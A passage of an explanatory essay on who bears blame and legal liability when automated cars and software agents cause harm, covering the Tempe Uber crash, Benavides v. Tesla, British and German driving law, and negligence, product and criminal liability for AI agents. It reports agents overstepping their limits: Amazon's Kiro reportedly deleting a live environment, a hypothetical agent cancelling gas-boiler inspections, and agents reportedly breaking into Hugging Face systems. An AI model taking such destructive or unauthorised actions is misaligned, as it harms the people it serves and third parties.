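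The direction is the same in every study, which is good evidence that the bias exists. But the last study is the best guide to what Americans in general think, and it found a gap of only 2.6 points out of 100. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both sides have erred, and they suggest that federal safety rules may have to compensate. Their first two studies support that worry much better than their last. Jurors also hear weeks of evidence and argument rather than reading a paragraph, and in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) a jury did hold the carmaker partly responsible.

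The invented crashes also leave out the phone on which the Tempe driver was streaming a television show, a detail that mattered in that case. Participants are told only that the human backup failed to act. Mentioning a show would probably have widened the gap in blame and made it harder to say how much of the extra blame was bias and how much the driver deserved.

### "User error" at Amazon

Companies that use software agents now have the same choice of explanations. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had been down for 13 hours the previous December. According to Reuters' summary of the story, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

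In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was very limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user configures it otherwise. The Decoder reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

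Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, treat this as a textbook moral crumple zone. They write that the agent deleted the environment without asking anyone, that no human could have intervened in time, and that the engineer still took the blame. Their account relies on second-hand reports and goes well beyond what Amazon has confirmed. Amazon did not name an engineer in its statement or say that it had disciplined anyone, so the public record does not show harm to a particular person, which is central to Elish's idea.

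Amazon's explanation may also be true, but it is incomplete. Correct access controls would have prevented the damage, but permissions explain only why the action was possible. If the newspaper's account is correct, someone should also ask why the product treated deleting a working system as a sensible way to make a change. Amazon builds and sells Kiro, used it here and employs the engineers, so calling the incident "user error" shifts blame from its product to its employees.

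Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. After Tempe, Uber likewise put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring drivers' attention as they drove, and worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking on. Such changes aren't admissions of fault, but they show that the companies were in a position to make them.

### When the nearest human really is negligent

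Elish's idea can be applied too generously. Vasquez bore some of the blame. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on jaywalkers, and she knew the rule about phones. The show was already streaming when the car left the garage, so her distraction was not the gradual loss of attention that makes long monitoring hard for anyone. If every operator of an automated system counts as a crumple zone, nobody in that job can ever be at fault, which Herzberg's family would rightly find hard to accept.

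A fairer approach is to compare each party's share of the blame with its share of the control. This means listing what could have prevented the harm or reduced it, and asking who could have changed each item, given what they knew at the time. Four kinds of control cover most of the Tempe crash:

| | What Vasquez could have done | What Uber could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nothing | Made the software expect jaywalkers and remember where an object had been |
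| Staffing | Nothing | Kept a second person in the car |
| Warnings | Nothing | Kept Volvo's collision warning, which in the simulation sounded 2.5 seconds before impact |
| Timing | Watched the road, which would have given her several seconds | Let the car brake as soon as it detected an emergency |

Vasquez controlled only one of the four, but that was probably enough to save Herzberg's life, so she deserves real blame. Uber had some control over all four, and it knew from the 18 earlier cases that its operators used their phones. Their shares of the blame don't have to add up to 100%, because two parties may each have been able to prevent the same death. The unfairness in Tempe is that Uber had most of the control and faced no charge, and excusing Vasquez would not correct that.

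The same comparison shows that the candle company's employee wasn't to blame. She didn't design the agent, set the limit, receive a warning or have a chance to act. If the order had cost $5,200 and she had approved it while a red banner showed "new supplier, no trading history", she would have controlled the last step and would deserve some of the blame. Her share would depend on whether the managers had given her 72 seconds or seven seconds for each order, and on how many of those banners were false alarms.

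At Amazon, who is to blame depends on who configured the access controls, which the company hasn't said. If the engineer broke a clear rule by widening the agent's permissions, "user error" is fair to that extent. If the engineer inherited a role that someone else had set up too broadly, the organisation made the error.

This comparison is a matter of judgement, and hindsight can distort it because missing safeguards look obvious after a crash. The qualification "given what they knew at the time" therefore has to apply to companies as well as operators. It does little to excuse Uber, which had used two operators until a few months before the crash.

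### The corrections nobody counts

Medsker and Virmani think Elish's idea leaves out what operators do when nothing goes wrong. In their view, the people around an automated system also correct its errors before they cause harm, and the system then gets the credit for being reliable. Their examples are data labellers, content moderators and junior staff, whose error reports often become data for the next round of training instead of reaching anyone as professional opinions. They base this argument on philosophy and earlier studies of hidden labour, and do not measure how much correcting these workers do.

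Uber's operators in Tempe told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, which it was not designed to account for. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Some of those trips may have ended safely because a person braked, though the Board doesn't say how many. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system disengaged and Vasquez took over within three seconds.

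These corrections affect who gets blamed because they change how both parties' records look. Suppose the candle company's agent gets 20 delivery addresses wrong in a month, and the employee fixes 19 of them before the orders go out. The owner hears about one lost parcel and concludes that the agent is almost perfect and the employee was careless, even though she caught 95% of the agent's mistakes. He may then decide that the agent needs less supervision and give her other work, and the next month more of its mistakes will get through. A simple log of every correction would prevent this, provided that somebody reads it before something goes wrong.

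## How driving law moves responsibility from driver to company

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors could charge the safety driver or the company, but criminal law gave them no way to divide the blame between the two, as civil juries routinely do. In most cars on American roads, the person behind the wheel is still the driver, and a court divides the fault after a crash. Britain has passed a law that will move many of the driver's duties to a company before the car goes into use. Mercedes has promised to take responsibility for its own system. In California, police can now report a robotaxi company for a traffic violation when its car has no driver to ticket.

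### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

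The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed had happened, which was much of the story. Tesla's cruise control would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the impact, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn him about any of them, and its emergency brakes never engaged.

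McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at stop signs was his job. He also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study who drove into an obstacle they were looking at seem to have held both beliefs too.

Tesla's records showed that McGee supervised Autopilot poorly. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off when the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. He could clear a strikeout by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive, and he often did. On the day of the crash he had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

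### What each side argued

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for selling a defective car and for failing to warn about it. Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. One asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The other asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The plaintiffs named three things the car should have had:

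- a restriction that kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, such as the two-lane county road where McGee was using it
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) put the whole blame on McGee, who was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and admitted he would not have crashed if he had been looking. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the company made the product, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also said the plaintiffs' experts never identified a car with all the features they wanted. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla on appeal, adds that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars brake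 for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind.

Tesla's argument is strongest on braking. It is much weaker on the other two features, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera pointed at the driver's face and a map that confined the system to certain highways. Tesla can fairly reply that one competitor's design does not make an industry standard. But Tesla had itself identified where drivers should use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Its manual told them to use it only on highways and limited-access roads, and the company left them to enforce that limit.

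Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. They had to persuade the jury that Autopilot had made McGee complacent and that a stricter system would have changed what he did. Their expert Mary Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without automation. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

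On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant, but Florida juries can assign a share of fault to someone outside the case.

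### Why Tesla owes more than a third of the harm

The jury valued the harm at $129 million (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). Under a Florida rule (published by the Florida Senate), each liable party pays only its own percentage of that amount, so Tesla does not have to cover whatever McGee's settlement left unpaid.

| | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm found by the jury | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
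| McGee's 67% | $39.53 million | $46.9 million | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's 33% (compensatory damages) | $19.47 million | $23.1 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | shared | shared | $200 million |
| Tesla's bill | | | $242.57 million |

Tesla owes nearly twice the dollar value of the harm because the jury added punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, and did not reduce them for McGee's fault. To award them, jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by Tesla. They could also consider Tesla's wealth, since a sum that would ruin a small firm might have no effect on a company worth about a trillion dollars.

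The jurors had heard evidence about Tesla's marketing, including a commercial with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Nothing showed that McGee had seen the commercial, which makes it weaker evidence of what caused this crash. But a jury deciding on punishment may still consider how a company described a product that depended on the driver's attention. The judge also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for quoting some of Elon Musk's statements out of context.

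Tesla could have paid far less. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, and Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused.

### The same fault, with the driver as the victim

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. A driver who bears 67% of the fault would recover no damages in most states.

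Suppose a similar crash today injures only the driver, her losses are $10 million, and a jury divides the fault the same way. Under *pure comparative negligence*, Florida's rule until 2023, she would receive Tesla's 33%, or $3.3 million. Under *modified comparative negligence*, she receives nothing if her share of the fault passes a threshold. Florida's current statute bars anyone more than 50% at fault for their own harm from recovering damages in a negligence action, which under Florida law includes product liability claims. The law firm Wilson Elser counts 34 other states with some version of modified comparative negligence.

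Tesla may owe hundreds of millions of dollars if the car kills a pedestrian but nothing if it kills the driver, even though the defect and Tesla's share of the fault are the same in both crashes. The Florida rule weakens the pressure on a carmaker to design for inattentive drivers, because they are the people most likely to be in the car when it crashes, though there is a case for making careless people bear their own losses. In this example, the difference between assigning the driver 49% and 51% of the fault is worth $5.1 million under the rule, even though two juries that reached those figures would hardly disagree about the facts.

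### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that the evidence more than supported the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Part of the dispute there is over how to calculate the cap on punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times a claimant's compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater, according to the 2024 text in Syfert Injury Law Firm's *Florida Statute 768.73*. Tesla wants the court to triple only its own share of the compensatory damages, $42.57 million, which would cap punitive damages at $127.7 million and bring the total to about $170 million. Tripling the full $129 million would put the cap at $387 million, and the jury's $200 million punitive award would stand. In July the attorneys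 general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Tesla also argues that it should owe no punitive damages. It cites *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court ruled in 2025 that evidence about another fatal Autopilot crash did not meet the state's standard for punitive damages. Tesla says the records in the two cases are materially identical. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, the amount Tesla owes could fall by more than four-fifths even if its share of the blame stays at 33%.

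In September, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In its latest filing, reported on 9 November, Tesla again asked the court to vacate the judgment (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). By then, more than seven years had passed since the crash.

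### Britain assigns the duties in advance

Even a jury that divides fault precisely cannot tell a driver on the road what she has to watch. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle that before the journey begins. It covers England, Wales and Scotland and works in stages.

The British government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test. The maker must intend a feature of the vehicle to drive it without a person controlling it or watching the road, ready to step in at once. The vehicle must also be able to drive itself this way safely and legally in the places and conditions the authorisation covers. Unlike an SAE level, which rests on the maker's intention alone, the test therefore requires proof of ability. The principles behind the test must be written with the aim of making cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A feature that needs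 constant supervision, such as Autopilot, cannot pass.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is usually the carmaker or the software developer. The company must be of good repute, have the money to meet its obligations, and keep the vehicle up to the standard of the self-driving test for as long as the authorisation lasts. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company is not prosecuted as a human driver would be, but it and its managers can face criminal charges for withholding safety information or giving false safety information.

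Some authorised features need a person who can take over. While such a feature is on, that person is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. She keeps many of a driver's other duties, including holding a licence, staying sober, insuring the car, keeping it roadworthy and making sure that children wear seat belts.

To hand over control, the car must issue a transition demand that the person in the driver's seat can perceive, and give her enough time to prepare and take over. The Act does not specify a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and be able to cope safely if she does nothing.

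Suppose Nadia, the commuter with the traffic-jam feature, takes her car to Britain once the scheme is running and the feature has its authorisation:

| What is happening | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| Nadia drives by hand or with ordinary highway assistance | Nadia |
| The traffic-jam feature is driving | The company, to the regulator |
| The car has asked her to take over, and the time allowed has not run out | The company, to the regulator |
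| She has taken the wheel | Nadia |
| The time has run out and she has not responded | Nadia has lost her immunity, though the company must still have built a car that deals with this safely |

The last row is the harshest for her, since she could be charged over driving she was not physically doing. The charge is defensible if she ignored a clear signal so that she could finish an email. If she had a stroke, nobody should prosecute her, and the ordinary requirement of fault ought to protect her.

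The Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies that designed the British scheme, did not want anyone to rely on the user-in-charge to notice a problem without a transition demand, so the car has to detect the failure and issue one. SAE expects a Level 3 user to respond to an "evident" failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the car issues no request. Koopman doubts that people can do this.

*Journeys with no user-in-charge.* A driverless taxi needs a licensed operator, which must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The operator may be the self-driving entity itself or a different company, such as a taxi firm that runs another company's cars. The taxi's passengers have no driving duties.

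A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Under this law, Angulo could have claimed from the insurer without four years of litigation over whether the car's design was defective.

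But the new authorisation scheme is not yet in force, so a person using automation from the driver's seat in Britain is still the driver. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and ministers have since moved the scheme's planned start from 2026 to late 2027. Even after it starts, the immunity will not help someone in McGee's position, because it covers only driving that needs no human supervision.

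### Germany lets the driver look away

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a person who switches on an approved automated system is still legally the driver, but she may turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls. She must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts her, or when she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

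This gives her less protection than the British immunity, because she is allowed to look away from the road but still has a duty to notice the obvious. If heavy snow starts to fall while she is watching a film and the car doesn't prompt her, a court may have to decide whether the snow should have been obvious to her.

German law can be less exact about the driver partly because victims do not have to prove she was at fault. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for harm it causes in operation whether or not anyone was careless, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. The insurer can still pursue the manufacturer over a defect. The 2017 law also requires the car to record when control passes between driver and system, which is likely to be central to a later dispute.

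A second law, from 2021, allows driverless cars in approved areas. It requires *technical supervision* by a named human, who may sit in a control centre and does not have to watch the car continuously. If the car meets an obstacle it can't handle within its rules, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. She must also be able to switch the driving system off. If the car makes an emergency stop, she must contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic. The keeper must arrange this supervision and insure the supervisor, and the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is safe and train the people involved.

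Britain makes a licensed company responsible for overseeing the journey, while Germany also requires a particular person to be responsible. This makes it clear whom to call, but it could create the kind of job in which Elish's crumple zones form. The risk depends largely on how many cars that person supervises. German law reduces it by requiring the car to reach a safe state without her, so a slow response from the control centre should delay traffic rather than cause a collision.

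### What Mercedes promised

Mercedes-Benz accepted some of this responsibility before any statute shifted it from the driver. In 2022, as it launched Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, the company said it would take legal responsibility for accidents the system caused while driving. Mercedes had good reason to do so, because drivers are unlikely to pay for a system that lets them read while it drives if they are still responsible for its accidents.

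Mercedes's promise to take responsibility was narrow because Drive Pilot worked only in limited conditions. Its top speed on German motorways was at first 60 km/h, which Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h. In California and Nevada, the limit was 40 mph. The system originally needed a mapped motorway, daylight, good weather and traffic ahead to follow. The driver had to stay awake, remain in her seat and take over within ten seconds of a request. Mercedes did not promise to take responsibility if she ignored the request or used the system in another way the company forbade.

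Within those limits, Mercedes accepted liability for the risks it controlled, since it chose the roads and speeds and told drivers they could stop watching. But a company's public statement is weaker than a statute. A victim would still have to prove her claim under ordinary law, a later owner of the car may not know what Mercedes told journalists in 2022, and the company can stop offering the feature. In January 2026, after weak demand and high costs, Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the updated S-Class. Cars already on the road can still have it, but buyers of the new S-Class get a more capable Level 2 system that requires them to keep watching the road.

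### Notices for cars with nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket, because the state's procedure for moving violations was designed for human drivers.

A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule. The notice goes to the company that holds the car's permit. It is not a fine, but the company must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can investigate and restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

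An ordinary traffic fine would be a trivial expense for a company with thousands of cars, though critics may find it odd that a motorist pays for an illegal U-turn and the company does not. The company's whole business in the state depends on its permit, which the California DMV can suspend. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

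The notices also suit the way software goes wrong. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet may all run the same program and make the same mistake at the same junction. Fifty notices about that junction would show a pattern that fifty separate fines might hide. This works only if officers bother to write notices when no driver is present, and if someone at the DMV reads them together.

### Criminal charges at Level 3

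William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman argued that a carmaker's promise to pay cannot keep its customer out of prison. Their article, *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, appeared in JURIST in August 2023, shortly before Drive Pilot's American launch. They raise three problems.

An American court does not have to accept a manufacturer's description of its automated driving feature. Mercedes may tell a customer that she can read a book while the car drives, but a prosecutor may still treat her as the driver unless state law supports that claim. It is also unclear whether she becomes responsible again as soon as the car signals her to take over or only after a grace period, such as ten seconds. The car might hand over control in a situation from which nobody could recover. If she is not criminally responsible for a fatal crash, it is uncertain whether the manufacturer is.

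Widen and Koopman support the first point with the convictions of the safety driver in Tempe and of a Tesla owner in California whose car killed two people while Autopilot was engaged. Neither case shows that a Level 3 user would be convicted, because both drivers had been told to watch the road. Criminal negligence would be much harder to prove against someone who did what the manual and the state's permit allowed. Even so, few people would buy a car knowing they might have to test that defence at trial, and Widen and Koopman are right that the legislature should settle the question in advance.

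The British Act gives drivers an immunity that binds prosecutors and lasts until the driver takes control or the time allowed runs out. This removes most of the uncertainty about the handover, but it doesn't protect a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds and finds the crash unavoidable. A court should judge her by what a careful driver could have done from that position. For companies, Britain relies on regulatory penalties and on offences concerning safety information, so if a company described its system honestly, a fatal error by that system may lead to no criminal conviction. If the company took every reasonable precaution, a conviction would only provide someone to blame, though Sparrow would probably object that without one, nobody answers for the death.

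### When the driver stops paying attention

These reforms leave out Level 2, the level of the car that killed Benavides. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), Koopman applies his earlier argument that people stop watching automation that rarely fails to the question of fault. After a crash involving an inattentive driver, he would have investigators ask whether the car's monitoring detected the inattention and, if so, whether the car did anything to reduce the risk, such as slowing down and eventually stopping somewhere safe. He counts a failure to detect inattention as a shortcoming of the monitoring system that contributed to the crash. He also thinks that dangerous behaviour by the car should count as a design defect if an ordinary supervisor could not be expected to correct it.

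Koopman frames these as engineering requirements, but a legislature could turn them into a rule of evidence, a *presumption of defect*. If an inattentive driver crashed with automation engaged, the court would assume the design was defective unless the maker proved otherwise, for example by showing that the car had noticed the driver's inattention and responded properly. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to prove a defect themselves.

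The best reason for such a presumption is that the maker has the evidence. Tesla had recorded all 23 of McGee's strikeouts. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later found it, which is help that injured people rarely have.

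A presumption should cover only whether the car was defective, not whether the defect caused the crash. Drivers dropped their phones and ran stop signs before Autopilot existed, and a maker should not pay for a crash that would have happened in any car. The maker also needs a realistic way to rebut the presumption. If no monitoring system could be good enough, the rule would amount to strict liability, and lawmakers who want that should debate it openly.

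Manufacturers object to this approach. Tesla argues that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that companies will leave out a safety feature if including it exposes them to liability for lacking others. The Chamber's warning deserves attention because some driver assistance prevents crashes, and a rule that punished only the companies that added safety features would be perverse. A group of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both predictions are plausible, but each side would gain financially if courts accepted its prediction.

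The claim about insurance does not fit the compensatory part of the verdict well, because an insurer would have covered all of the harm and the jury assigned two-thirds of it to McGee. Designers could also have planned for his recklessness. Florida's consumer test includes foreseeable misuse, and Tesla's system had repeatedly detected his inattention but still let him restart Autopilot from the side of the road. The manufacturers have a better case against the $200 million in punitive damages, which depend on whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment. A court could strike out that sum and still find that a company must do more than repeat a warning sound when it knows a driver is inattentive.

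## Who is liable for what a software agent does

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could draw on long-settled law about careless drivers and defective cars. Few statutes mention AI agents, so a person harmed by one usually has to rely on rules developed for people, companies and products. Most of those rules depend on what somebody did, knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when software chose the harmful step.

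The word "agent" can mislead because it has different meanings in computer science and law. Desai (2026) gives both in a law article on AI agents. In computer science, a rational agent selects the action expected to score best on its performance measure. In the common law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, under her control, and can change her legal position, for example by signing a contract in her name. Software can meet only the first definition. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This works against companies, because an employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was pursuing his own ends, and an instrument has none.

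### "A separate legal entity"

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after the trip, and it refused his application. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page with the correct policy.

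Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me*, he had to establish negligent misrepresentation by showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that he relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had given it no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal did not require the customer to identify who had been careless. Such a requirement might have made negligence hard to prove, because a customer has no way to find that out when software composed the answer. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

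Air Canada had also argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible.

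*Moffatt* does not bind any court. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. It was also an easy case for attribution, since the airline had put the chatbot on its own site to answer its own customers. A company's link to an agent's acts is less obvious when the agent acts on somebody else's website in a way the company never wanted.

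Contracts are also fairly easy to attribute. Baker McKenzie's *United States* (2026) describes the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, under which a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" made it without human review. The agent's action must be "legally attributable" to the person being bound, which the Act leaves to courts to decide. A court might look at the permissions the company gave the agent (actual authority) and at what the company led the other side to believe (apparent authority). If the candle company's agent had ordered $4,800 worth of boxes from an honest supplier, the company would almost certainly have had to pay, even if it didn't need them.

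### What a negligence claim requires

For harms outside a contract, the usual claim is negligence. Suppose a property company tells a software agent to reduce the company's running costs. The agent cancels the contract for inspecting gas boilers, a boiler leaks, and carbon monoxide makes a tenant ill. Like any negligence claimant, she has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her illness through that failure.

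The tenant can easily show that her landlord owed her a duty. On precautions, the company will argue that nobody could have predicted the agent would cancel that particular contract. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. She can therefore argue that an agent with orders to cut costs and permission to cancel anything might well cancel something that kept people safe. Her claim is weaker if the agent did something bizarre and unrelated to its task.

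AI companies' own statements have made it easier to prove that harm by their agents was foreseeable. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) notes that company leaders have recently said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm others. A developer whose chief executive has said this publicly will struggle to convince a jury that it did not know of the risk, while a small landlord that bought the agent after seeing reassuring marketing could more plausibly claim ignorance.

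To prove causation, the tenant must show that an inspection would probably have found the leak, which is an ordinary question of fact. She must also answer the argument that the agent's own decision broke the chain between the company's carelessness and her illness. A stranger's deliberate act can sometimes break that chain in law, because the stranger is then the proper person to sue. The argument makes little sense for software, because nobody can sue it.

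The developer is harder to hold liable than the landlord. It never dealt with the tenant, and it can argue that the landlord chose the agent's permissions. To show what precautions the developer neglected, the tenant may need its test results and the agent's logs, neither of which she will have when she files her claim.

### Defective software in Europe

EU Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, makes product liability claims over software easier by expressly treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its preamble treats a substantial update, or a substantial change through continued learning, as a new release, so an agent released before that date may come under the directive later.

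The injured tenant would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She would not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A developer can therefore be liable for a defect that results from what the agent learned later.

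She would also get help with proof. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer may rebut these presumptions.

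Autonomy still gives the developer one promising defence. Where national law keeps it, a developer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective and depends on what could have been known. A developer that skipped an available safety test therefore could not rely on its own ignorance, even though it may be tempted to argue that every unwelcome behaviour was undiscoverable because nobody can fully read the model's reasoning.

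The directive's larger limits are on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim compensation, not companies or governments. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring agent therefore has no claim under the directive, unlike the tenant made ill by carbon monoxide.

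In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of those other harms. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain under 27 sets of national rules, and a claimant who has lost only money or a job opportunity has to explain what went wrong inside the system, with less help than the directive would have provided.

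The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but Dickinson Wright notes that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025. That September, U.S. senators introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill to set legal standards for advanced AI products.

### When the law requires intent

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, and an agent can now do it without instructions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a Senate hearing that autumn, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports about the attack, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

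Substituting an employee for the agent shows how serious the acts were, but it also adds the knowledge that is missing in the agent's case, because an employee who breaks into a computer knows what he is doing. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at the AI companies told their agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for such cases.

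Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He thinks only the organisation involved in the first incident could say it did not know that agents behave this way, and that after a second or third, a company running similar agents acts knowingly. His argument is good for negligence, where a known risk calls for precautions. It is less convincing for a crime that requires knowledge of a particular intrusion. A manager who expects two fraudulent orders a year knows about a risk, but she doesn't know that today's order is one of them. Criminal lawyers usually call consciously taking an unjustified risk recklessness, and a court can convict someone on that basis only if the statute makes recklessness sufficient.

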